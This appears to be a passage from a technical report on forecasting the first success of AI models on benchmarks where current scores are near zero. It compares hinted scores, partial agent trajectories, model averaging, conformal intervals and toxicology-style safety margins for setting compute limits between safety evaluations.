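At $H = 0.5$, the two models in the running example would score 50.005% and 50.025%. Both scores are far above the floor, but the difference between them has halved. Two models that never succeed without hints get identical scores at every hint level, however much their abilities differ. Forecasts from this control were very poor.

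They prove more generally that measuring hinted scores cannot improve the best possible forecast if the hinted score depends only on the hint level and the unhinted score, through a known formula that is the same for every model. Anyone who has the unhinted scores can then calculate the hinted ones. A hint is useful only if models with the same unhinted score get different scores with it.

The result also explains why, if all tasks are equally hard, pass@k adds no information about future models beyond a precise measurement of the success rate per attempt. It then depends only on that rate and $k$. When tasks differ in difficulty, two models with the same average success rate can have different pass@k scores, and the difference can help a forecast. In van Adrichem and colleagues' tests, treating pass@k as a hint generally beat the plain sigmoid but did worse than the average of masking and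 truncation.

The same reasoning applies to the floored sigmoid. Without the floor and with a ceiling of 100%, it is a logistic curve, and the two exact rates in the running example already fix the first success at 3.30 decades. Hinted scores that followed the formula would not change that forecast, but would reduce the number of attempts needed to make it. Measuring a rate of 0.05% to within a tenth of its value takes about 200,000 attempts, while measuring a hinted score of 24% to the same relative precision takes about 320.

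Hints add more information when scores have a floor, because models with the same unhinted score can then have different hinted scores. Hints can also reveal a wrong choice of curve, because with enough help a weak model reaches the middle of the scale, where S-curves with low and high ceilings look different. But this only shows the shape of the curve as hints increase, and the forecaster still has to assume that the curve would have the same shape as compute increases.

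### Partial trajectories for coding agents

On agent benchmarks, base models (models before post-training) often fail because they cannot use the software tools, whatever they know about programming. Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026), in *Before They Can Solve*, get around this by starting them partway through a successful attempt. They record a leading model's steps on a coding task and rerun the task's tests after every change to the code. The first change that makes the tests pass is the *decisive step*. The base model receives everything before that step, and Yu and colleagues measure it in three ways:

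- the probability it assigns to the decisive step, in bits per byte;
- how often it picks that step from four options, three of which fail the tests;
- how often at least one of $K$ continuations that it writes itself passes the tests.

They compared ten base models' results on these measures with the same models' SWE-bench Verified scores after post-training. The table shows Spearman's $\rho$ for recorded attempts from two benchmarks. A $\rho$ of 1 means that two rankings agree perfectly.

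| Measure | DeepSWE attempts | SWE-bench Verified attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the decisive step | 0.964 | 0.915 |
| Choice from four options | 0.867 | 0.903 |
| At least one success in 32 continuations | 0.951 | 0.906 |

For comparison, the base models' scores on HumanEval, which tests short programming problems, correlated at −0.394 with the later results. Some of the agreement in the table could come from differences between companies' post-training methods, since better-resourced companies may do both pretraining and post-training well. Yu and colleagues therefore gave three of the base models identical further training. The three measures still ranked these models correctly when the recorded attempts came from a third benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but the agreement was weaker with some other sources of attempts.

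Too much help can hide differences between models again. With attempts from SWE-bench Verified, the correlation for continuations was 0.988 at $K = 16$ but fell to 0.906 at $K = 32$, where success rates reached 84% and two of the models tied.

These results show that partial trajectories can rank base models that would score near zero on the full task. They do not predict what score a model will reach or how much compute a first success will take. Yu and colleagues always start the model just before the decisive step, so they measure only one level of help and cannot trace a curve back to the unaided task. A forecaster could get such a curve by starting models at different points in the recorded attempt and fitting a joint formula. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest this kind of hint for agent benchmarks and recommend trying hints in safety evaluations, but have not tested either idea.

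## Forecast ranges and safety margins that allow for several curves

A forecast interval from one curve leaves out uncertainty about the curve's shape. To include it, a forecaster can average several curves, weight them by their past errors, take the widest range that the acceptable curves allow, or build an interval directly from past errors. All four methods work best when some curves fit the scores visibly better than others, which rarely happens when scores are near zero.

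### Bayesian model averaging

In Bayesian model averaging, the "models" are the candidate curves. The forecaster gives each curve a prior weight $w_i$, the probability that it is right before seeing any scores, and then updates the weights with the data:

$$P(M_i \mid D) = \frac{w_i L_i}{\sum_j w_j L_j}, \qquad P(x^* \mid D) = \sum_i P(M_i \mid D)\, P(x^* \mid M_i, D).$$

Here $D$ is the data, $M_i$ is curve $i$, and $x^*$ is the first success. $L_i$ is the probability of the data under curve $i$, averaged over the parameter values the forecaster considers plausible. The second formula mixes the curves' forecasts in proportion to their updated weights.

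In the running example, the update changes nothing. The power law, the probit curve and the minus-log-score form all pass exactly through both known rates, so at their best fit they make the observed successes equally probable. If the $L_i$ are equal, the formula simply returns the prior weights. (The $L_i$ can differ somewhat because of the averaging over parameters, but the plausible parameter values are prior assumptions too.)

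Suppose each model makes 2 million attempts and the forecaster gives the three curves equal weight. The average forecast is 3.88 decades (factors of ten) of compute, with a 95% interval of about 3.1 to 4.7, which spans a factor of 38 in compute. If the forecaster instead puts 80% of the weight on the power law and 10% on each of the others, the same scores give an average of 3.47 decades, which is 2.6 times less compute.

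The choice of candidate curves matters as much as their weights. If the forecaster adds the logistic curve and again weights all the curves equally, the average falls from 3.88 to 3.74 decades. This happens because the logistic curve gives almost the same forecast as the power law, so that forecast now counts twice. One remedy is to group curves that give nearly the same forecast and divide a single weight among them.

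Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, suggest that combining several models may be the most defensible way to estimate risks from advanced AI. They cite weather forecasting, where Bayesian averaging has produced well-calibrated forecasts. But weather forecasters find out every day which models did well and adjust the weights accordingly. A forecaster with only near-zero benchmark scores has no record of which curves did well. Jackson and colleagues also point out that disagreement between models shows which assumptions matter most. In the running example, that assumption is how quickly growth slows, or whether it speeds up.

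### Weighting by held-out error

A forecaster can also weight the curves by how well they predicted stronger models in a backtest. One simple rule makes each weight inversely proportional to the square of the curve's error $e_i$:

$$w_i = \frac{1/e_i^2}{\sum_j 1/e_j^2}.$$

Under this weighting, a curve with half the error of another gets four times the weight. The running example has only two models, and fitting a two-parameter curve uses both, so neither can be held out to measure the error. Suppose there is a third model, a factor of ten below the smaller one, with a success rate of 0.002%, as the power law predicts. When each curve is fitted to the two weakest models, the power law predicts the largest model's 0.05% exactly, the probit curve predicts 0.043%, and the minus-log-score form predicts 0.039%.

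This backtest favours the power law only if the forecaster can measure the rates precisely enough. The three models would need to make about 33 million attempts in total for the probit curve's miss to reach two standard errors, even with the most efficient split, which gives about nine-tenths of the attempts to the two weakest models. With far fewer attempts, the weights would mostly reflect luck.

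Even precise weights may not carry over to another setting. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, compared six formulas for loss on nine sets of training runs, holding out roughly the top tenth of runs by compute for testing. Their own formula had the smallest error on eight of the nine sets. On the ninth, which consisted of small language models trained on simple stories, its typical error was about 18%, compared with 8% for a rival formula that did worse on the other eight. A forecaster who had taken weights from those eight sets would have favoured the wrong formula for the ninth.

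The broken power law did very well in the tests by Caballero and colleagues but poorly in those by Bryant and Liu. On one well-known set of language-model runs, its typical error was about 7%, compared with 2% for a simple formula without breaks. However, Bryant and Liu fitted the broken power law to a single combined quantity, while the simple formula used model size and amount of data separately. This difference in inputs may explain the gap in error better than the shape of the curve does.

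### The envelope of acceptable curves

An envelope avoids weights altogether. The forecaster decides which curves are acceptable, calculates an interval for each, and reports the lowest lower limit and the highest upper limit:

$$\left[\min_{i \in \mathcal{A}} \ell_i,\; \max_{i \in \mathcal{A}} u_i\right].$$

$\mathcal{A}$ is the set of acceptable curves, and $\ell_i$ and $u_i$ are the lower and upper limits of curve $i$'s interval. With 2 million attempts per model, the envelope of the three smooth curves runs from 3.06 to 4.79 decades.

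Deciding which curves are acceptable is difficult. If a good fit is enough, the log-linear fit qualifies, because it also passes exactly through both points, and the upper end of the envelope rises to around 50 decades. To exclude the line, the forecaster needs a reason beyond the two scores, such as its prediction of negative scores for slightly weaker models. Broken power laws can't be excluded that way, and letting the exponent double or halve at the larger model widens the range of central forecasts to between 2.15 and 5.58 decades.

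An envelope also has no probability attached, and one far-fetched candidate can set either end. This matters less if the user needs only one end. A safety team worries about an early first success, so it can ignore the straight line, while a developer planning a product may care more about the late end. Jackson and colleagues make a similar distinction for risk models. They say that setting a safety threshold may require conservative assumptions and upper-bound estimates, while rougher estimates may be enough to decide which protections to build first.

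### Conformal intervals along the axis of extrapolation

*Conformal prediction* builds an interval from the errors a method has already made. It does not assume that the curve is correct, because those errors include any that a wrong curve caused. However, the new error must resemble the old ones in the sense that all the errors are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

Bryant and Liu collect errors from repeated extrapolations rather than from randomly chosen training runs. Most randomly chosen runs lie between others that the forecaster has already fitted, so their errors would be misleading here.

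1. Sort the runs along the axis of extrapolation, such as compute.
2. Fit the curve to the lowest 40% of the runs.
3. Predict the loss of every run above the cut, and record each error as $r = \ln \hat{L} - \ln L$, where $\hat{L}$ is the predicted loss and $L$ the actual loss.
4. Raise the cut by five percentage points and repeat, stopping once it passes 85%.

If this produces $n$ errors, the 90% interval for a new prediction $\hat{L}$ is

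$$\left[\hat{L}\,e^{-q_+},\; \hat{L}\,e^{-q_-}\right].$$

To find $q_+$, the forecaster sorts the errors from smallest to largest and takes the one at position $0.95(n+1)$, rounded up. The error at the same position counting down from the largest is $q_-$. Suppose $q_+$ is 0.20 and $q_-$ is −0.05, so the curve has tended to predict too high. A predicted loss of 2.0 then gets an interval from 1.64 to 2.10, which extends further below the prediction than above it.

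The method needs at least 19 errors for a 90% interval of this kind, and the running example provides none. Bryant and Liu apply it only to loss, and they exclude task scores and emergent capabilities from the scope of their formula. A measured score of zero has no logarithm, so a forecaster using task scores near zero would need enough attempts to get some successes from every model.

A more basic problem is that errors near the floor are smaller than the errors of longer extrapolations. If the power law is true, the probit curve misses by 13% in the three-model backtest, at a distance of one decade. The same curve, refitted to the two strongest models and extended 2.29 decades beyond the larger one to the first success, predicts 1.05% when the true score is 2%, an error of almost half. The conformal interval has the same relative width at every distance, so one calibrated on short extrapolations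 will be too narrow for a long one.

A forecaster could calibrate across benchmarks instead. For each old benchmark, they would forecast the first success using only the models that scored near zero, then record the error in orders of magnitude. With 19 or more benchmarks, those errors would give an interval that includes the effect of breaks, because some of the old curves will have had them. The new benchmark would have to resemble the old ones, though, and the forecaster would have to include benchmarks that models still haven't solved, because leaving those out would make first successes look earlier than they usually are.

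### Forecasting emergence within a training run

Conformal intervals are easier to justify for repeated runs of the same training recipe. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, uses them to forecast when during training a model will become capable of induction, which means continuing a text by copying what followed the same word or symbol earlier on. Models usually develop a component that looks back at the preceding token first, and Howe uses that component as an early sign of induction.

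Howe trained 30 two-layer language models on an artificial language, with the same settings but different random starting points. Induction appeared after 5,650 to 7,400 training steps. The warning sign came a median of 975 steps earlier, about 15% of the way through training. A rule based on training loss was equally good at predicting the order in which the runs would develop induction, but gave only 50 steps' notice.

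Howe calibrated the forecast on 15 of the runs, and its 90% intervals contained the true time in all of the other 15. He then fixed the rule in advance and applied it to new runs. The intervals contained the true time in 10 of 10 runs with a wider model and 9 of 10 with a different artificial language. In other experiments, halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the delay between warning and capability. Howe therefore switched to a proportional rule, under which the predicted arrival of the capability is about 1.19 times the step at which the warning appears. The new rule's intervals contained the true time in all five runs with another new learning rate.

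The paper also tests for false alarms, which most forecasts of emergence do not. Howe trained models that could never learn induction, either because their data contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. At first, the warning sign appeared in none of them. He then designed a language in which looking at the preceding token was useful even without induction, and the warning sign appeared in all ten runs where induction was impossible. Requiring an early improvement in the model's behaviour at the same time removed these false alarms. When he used the right warning for each language, there were no false alarms in 33 runs where induction was impossible, though by the rule of three the true rate could still be as high as 9%.

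These are good results for a narrow problem. The models were small enough to train on one consumer graphics card, and Howe tested only one capability, which had a known precursor. He also examined published checkpoints from three larger model families, with up to about a billion parameters, and the precursor appeared before the capability in each. But those families provide too few comparable runs to test the timing forecasts. He worked alone and registered his predictions in his own public code repository rather than with a third party.

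Howe doesn't claim that the method works for frontier models. Nobody knows the precursor for most capabilities of concern. A frontier developer also typically has a single training run, with no repeated runs for calibration or deliberately blocked runs for measuring false alarms. Any change in the recipe could alter the timing. Even if developers solved these problems, the warning would come only after most of the training needed for the capability. Developers could use it to decide whether to stop a run, but not to forecast the first success of a model they haven't started training.

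### How toxicologists handle the same choice

Toxicologists have long had to choose a curve for responses close to zero. They test chemicals on animals at doses high enough to cause visible harm, then estimate a much lower dose that would cause very little. White, Cote and colleagues (2008), in *State-of-the-Science Workshop Report*, call the choice of curve a significant source of uncertainty in these estimates and discuss model averaging as a way to account for that uncertainty.

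The European Food Safety Authority's assessment of benzophenone, a flavouring also used in food packaging, shows how large the effect can be. The key data came from groups of 50 male rats. An abnormal growth of kidney tissue appeared in 1 rat at a dose of zero, 11 at 15 mg per kg of body weight per day, 29 at 30 mg and 34 at 60 mg. Silano, Bolognesi and colleagues (2017), in *Safety of benzophenone to be used as flavouring*, estimated the dose that would cause the growth in 10% of the rats that would not otherwise have had it. Seven curves passed their test of fit.

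| Curve | AIC | Weight | Estimated dose (mg/kg per day) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 201.22 | 21% | 11.0 | 5.30 to 14.6 |
| Hill | 201.22 | 21% | 12.0 | 5.76 to 14.7 |
| Log-probit | 201.80 | 15% | 7.7 | 3.38 to 11.8 |
| Log-logistic | 201.84 | 15% | 7.0 | 2.90 to 11.2 |
| Two-stage | 202.80 | 9% | 5.1 | 4.13 to 6.3 |
| Weibull | 202.80 | 9% | 5.1 | 1.59 to 9.3 |
| Gamma | 202.80 | 9% | 5.3 | 1.29 to 10.2 |
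| Weighted average | – | – | 8.4 | 3.1 to 13 |

The Akaike information criterion (AIC) measures how well a curve fits, with a penalty for each parameter. Lower values are better, and each curve's weight is proportional to $e^{-\text{AIC}/2}$. The seven AIC values are so close that the best curve gets only a little over twice the weight of the worst. Yet the lower ends of the intervals, which matter most for safety, differ by a factor of 4.5.

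The rat data provided much better evidence about curve shape than near-zero scores do. The responses ranged from 2% to 68%, which was enough to reject the plain logistic and probit curves, whose AIC values were about ten points higher. A forecaster with only the two scores in the running example could not reject either curve.

In 2009, an earlier panel had calculated lower limits of 3.1 to 7.4 mg and used the lowest, which amounts to using one end of an envelope. The averaged limit in 2017 was also 3.1 mg, so the 2017 panel kept the existing safe intake of 0.03 mg, a hundredth of that limit. If it had used the lowest limit from any single curve in the new analysis, 1.29 mg, the safe intake would have fallen by more than half.

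The authority's current *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment* (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2022) recommends Bayesian model averaging. Assessors use the lower end of the averaged interval as their starting point and report the ratio of the upper to the lower end as a measure of uncertainty. That ratio is about 4 for benzophenone, but 38 for the running example with equal weights, even after 2 million attempts per model.

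Averaging helps only if at least one candidate is roughly right. Cornforth, Matthews and colleagues (2015), in *Bacterial Cooperation Causes Systematic Errors in Pathogen Risk Assessment*, tested this in two experiments on moth larvae that had eaten bacterial spores. They fitted two standard curves to the doses that killed more than 20% of the larvae, then compared the predictions with deaths at lower doses. At the highest of these lower doses, the better-fitting curve overestimated deaths by 87% in one experiment and 161% in the other.

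Both curves assume that each bacterium acts independently. In fact, the bacteria share the toxins they produce, so a small number of them is less dangerous than independent action would imply. In the second experiment, the curve with the better AIC predicted that about 25% of larvae would die at the low dose, but only about 9.5% did. With its published parameters, the other curve predicts about 14.5%, which is still too high but closer, even though its AIC was far worse. Any weighted average of the two would also have been too high, and weighting by fit would have favoured the worse forecast. The same could happen to a benchmark forecaster whose candidate curves all lack a break.

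The direction of extrapolation also affects which errors are safer. Most participants in the workshop that White and colleagues describe preferred a straight line from the lowest observed responses down to zero dose, unless there was good evidence for another shape. If the true curve steepens as the dose rises, this line overstates the risk at low doses, which is the safer error. A benchmark forecaster extrapolates upwards, so if the curve steepens, a straight line through low scores understates the risk and is an unsafe default.

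Toxicologists also apply a safety margin to the dose they estimate from curves. Fitzgerald, Robinson and Pester (2004), in *Application of Benzo(a)pyrene and Coal Tar Tumor Dose–Response Data*, averaged the results of six curves to estimate the dose of a soil pollutant that would cause 5% extra tumours in mice. They then divided the average by 4,500, the product of separate factors for differences between species, differences between people, the quality of the data, and the type of harm. They admit that choosing such factors is probably the most subjective part of the process, but with a margin that large, the choice between reasonable curves matters much less.

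### A safety margin for the running example

A safety team can set a margin in compute, measured from the strongest model it has tested. Suppose the team wants a 95% chance that a new model will solve none of the 50 tasks, with one attempt at each. If the tasks are independent and equally hard, the highest acceptable success rate $p$ solves

$$(1-p)^{50} = 0.95, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 1 - 0.95^{1/50} \approx 0.1025\%.$$

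This limit is about twice the larger model's rate of 0.05%. Under the power law, the score grows fivefold per decade of compute, so it reaches the limit after $\log 2.05 / \log 5 = 0.45$ decades, or at 2.8 times the larger model's compute. The next table compares this margin with the expected first success, both as multiples of the larger model's compute.

| Curve | 95% chance of no success up to | Expected first success |
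|---|---|---|
| Power law | 2.8 times | 200 times |
| Probit | 3.1 times | 770 times |
| Minus-log-score | 3.3 times | 2,900 times |
| Exponent doubles one decade past the larger model | 2.8 times | 44 times |
| Exponent doubles at the larger model | 1.7 times | 14 times |
| Exponent halves at the larger model | 7.8 times | 38,000 times |

In the first four rows, the margin barely depends on the curve, but the compute at which the first success is expected ranges from 44 to 2,900 times the larger model's. This is because the score only has to double to use up the margin but has to grow fortyfold to reach the first success, and the curves diverge more over the larger increase.

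A break at the larger model affects both columns, but it adds far more error to the long forecast. If the exponent has doubled and a developer relying on the power law trains a model with 2.8 times the compute, the chance of at least one success is 10% instead of the expected 5%. At 200 times the compute, the power law predicts one solved task out of 50, while the curve with the doubled exponent predicts about 40.

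The margin also depends on how precisely the team knows the larger model's success rate. With five successes in 10,000 attempts, the 95% upper bound on the rate is 0.105%, which is over the limit, so there is no margin. With 100 successes in 200,000 attempts, the upper bound is 0.059%, and the margin under the power law is 2.2 times the larger model's compute. A single pass through the 50 tasks with no successes gives an upper bound of 5.8%, which is far over the limit. The team would need about 2,900 straight failures even to show that the tested model is within the limit.

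The margin also shrinks when a model gets more attempts. If a new model gets two attempts at each task, the margin under the power law falls from 2.8 to 1.04 times the larger model's compute. A margin calculated for one pass through a benchmark therefore cannot support a claim about a model that thousands of people will use.

### Could a break always lie just ahead?

A critic could object that the 1.7-fold margin assumes the exponent only doubles. If the exponent grew tenfold at the larger model, the margin would be 1.1-fold, and a large enough jump would leave almost no margin. No set of weak models can rule this out, because their scores would not show a sharp break before it happens. Accepting this objection fully would mean ruling out any larger model, however small the increase.

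The best response is to estimate how often such breaks happen. If upward breaks occur at random, with an average of $\lambda$ per decade of compute, the chance of at least one within $d$ decades is $1 - e^{-\lambda d}$. With one break every five decades, the chance is 9% over the 0.45 decades of the power law's margin and 37% over the 2.29 decades to its first success. With one every two decades, the chances are 20% and 68%. A shorter extrapolation is safer because it is less likely to include a break, and because any break has less distance over which to throw off the forecast.

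Forecasters can also use the frequency to decide how much weight to give the critic's curve. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the exponent doubles at the larger model and an 80% chance that it stays the same. At 2.8 times the compute, the chance of any success is 6%, only slightly above the 5% target. At 200 times the compute, the expected number of solved tasks is almost nine, and nearly all of that comes from the less likely curve. The longer-range forecast therefore depends mostly on the 20% probability, which forecasters cannot estimate from the weak models' scores.

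Nobody can estimate that probability from the existing evidence. Lourie and colleagues counted tasks whose scores departed from a simple trend, but not all of those departures were upward breaks, and the count doesn't give a rate per decade. Researchers also tend to study tasks that models eventually learned. The objection need not stop all progress, but a safety team still lacks a reliable value of $\lambda$. Until it has one, the team can choose the largest break it wants to guard against and state that choice openly.

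### Retesting intervals

Developers have also limited how much a model can scale up between tests. They measure this in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for new evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set the interval at a fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for sixfold. All three companies have since revised these documents, so these intervals may no longer apply.

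For the running example, the next table gives the chance that a model at the end of each of these intervals would solve at least one of the 50 tasks.

| Increase in compute | Power law | Exponent doubles at the larger model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4% | 6% |
| 4 times | 6% | 16% |
| 6 times | 8% | 26% |

Only the twofold interval keeps the chance below 5% under the power law, and no interval does if the exponent doubles. The longer intervals may still have been safe, because developers can test for weaker warning signs that appear before the dangerous ability, and Anthropic planned a sixfold safety buffer to go with its fourfold interval. But the buffer helps only if developers know the compute gap between the warning sign and the dangerous ability, and estimating that gap takes another extrapolation.

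Frequent tests also have to be precise. If the team retests at 1.7 times the compute, the power law predicts a success rate of 0.072% and the doubled exponent predicts 0.103%. Telling them apart takes about 43,000 attempts, or some 860 per task. The limit stays at 0.1025% after each retest, so each rise in the measured rate leaves less room for the next model. *Safety Cases* calls for a large margin in an inability argument, but in this example the margin is already small before the team trains anything new.

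Better tools and prompts can also use up the margin, without any extra training compute. They raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's log-odds of success on SWE-bench Verified by 1.2. The same gain would raise the larger model's success rate from 0.05% to about 0.17%, well past the limit. To allow for gains after training, the early frameworks from Anthropic and Google DeepMind also called for new tests every three months.
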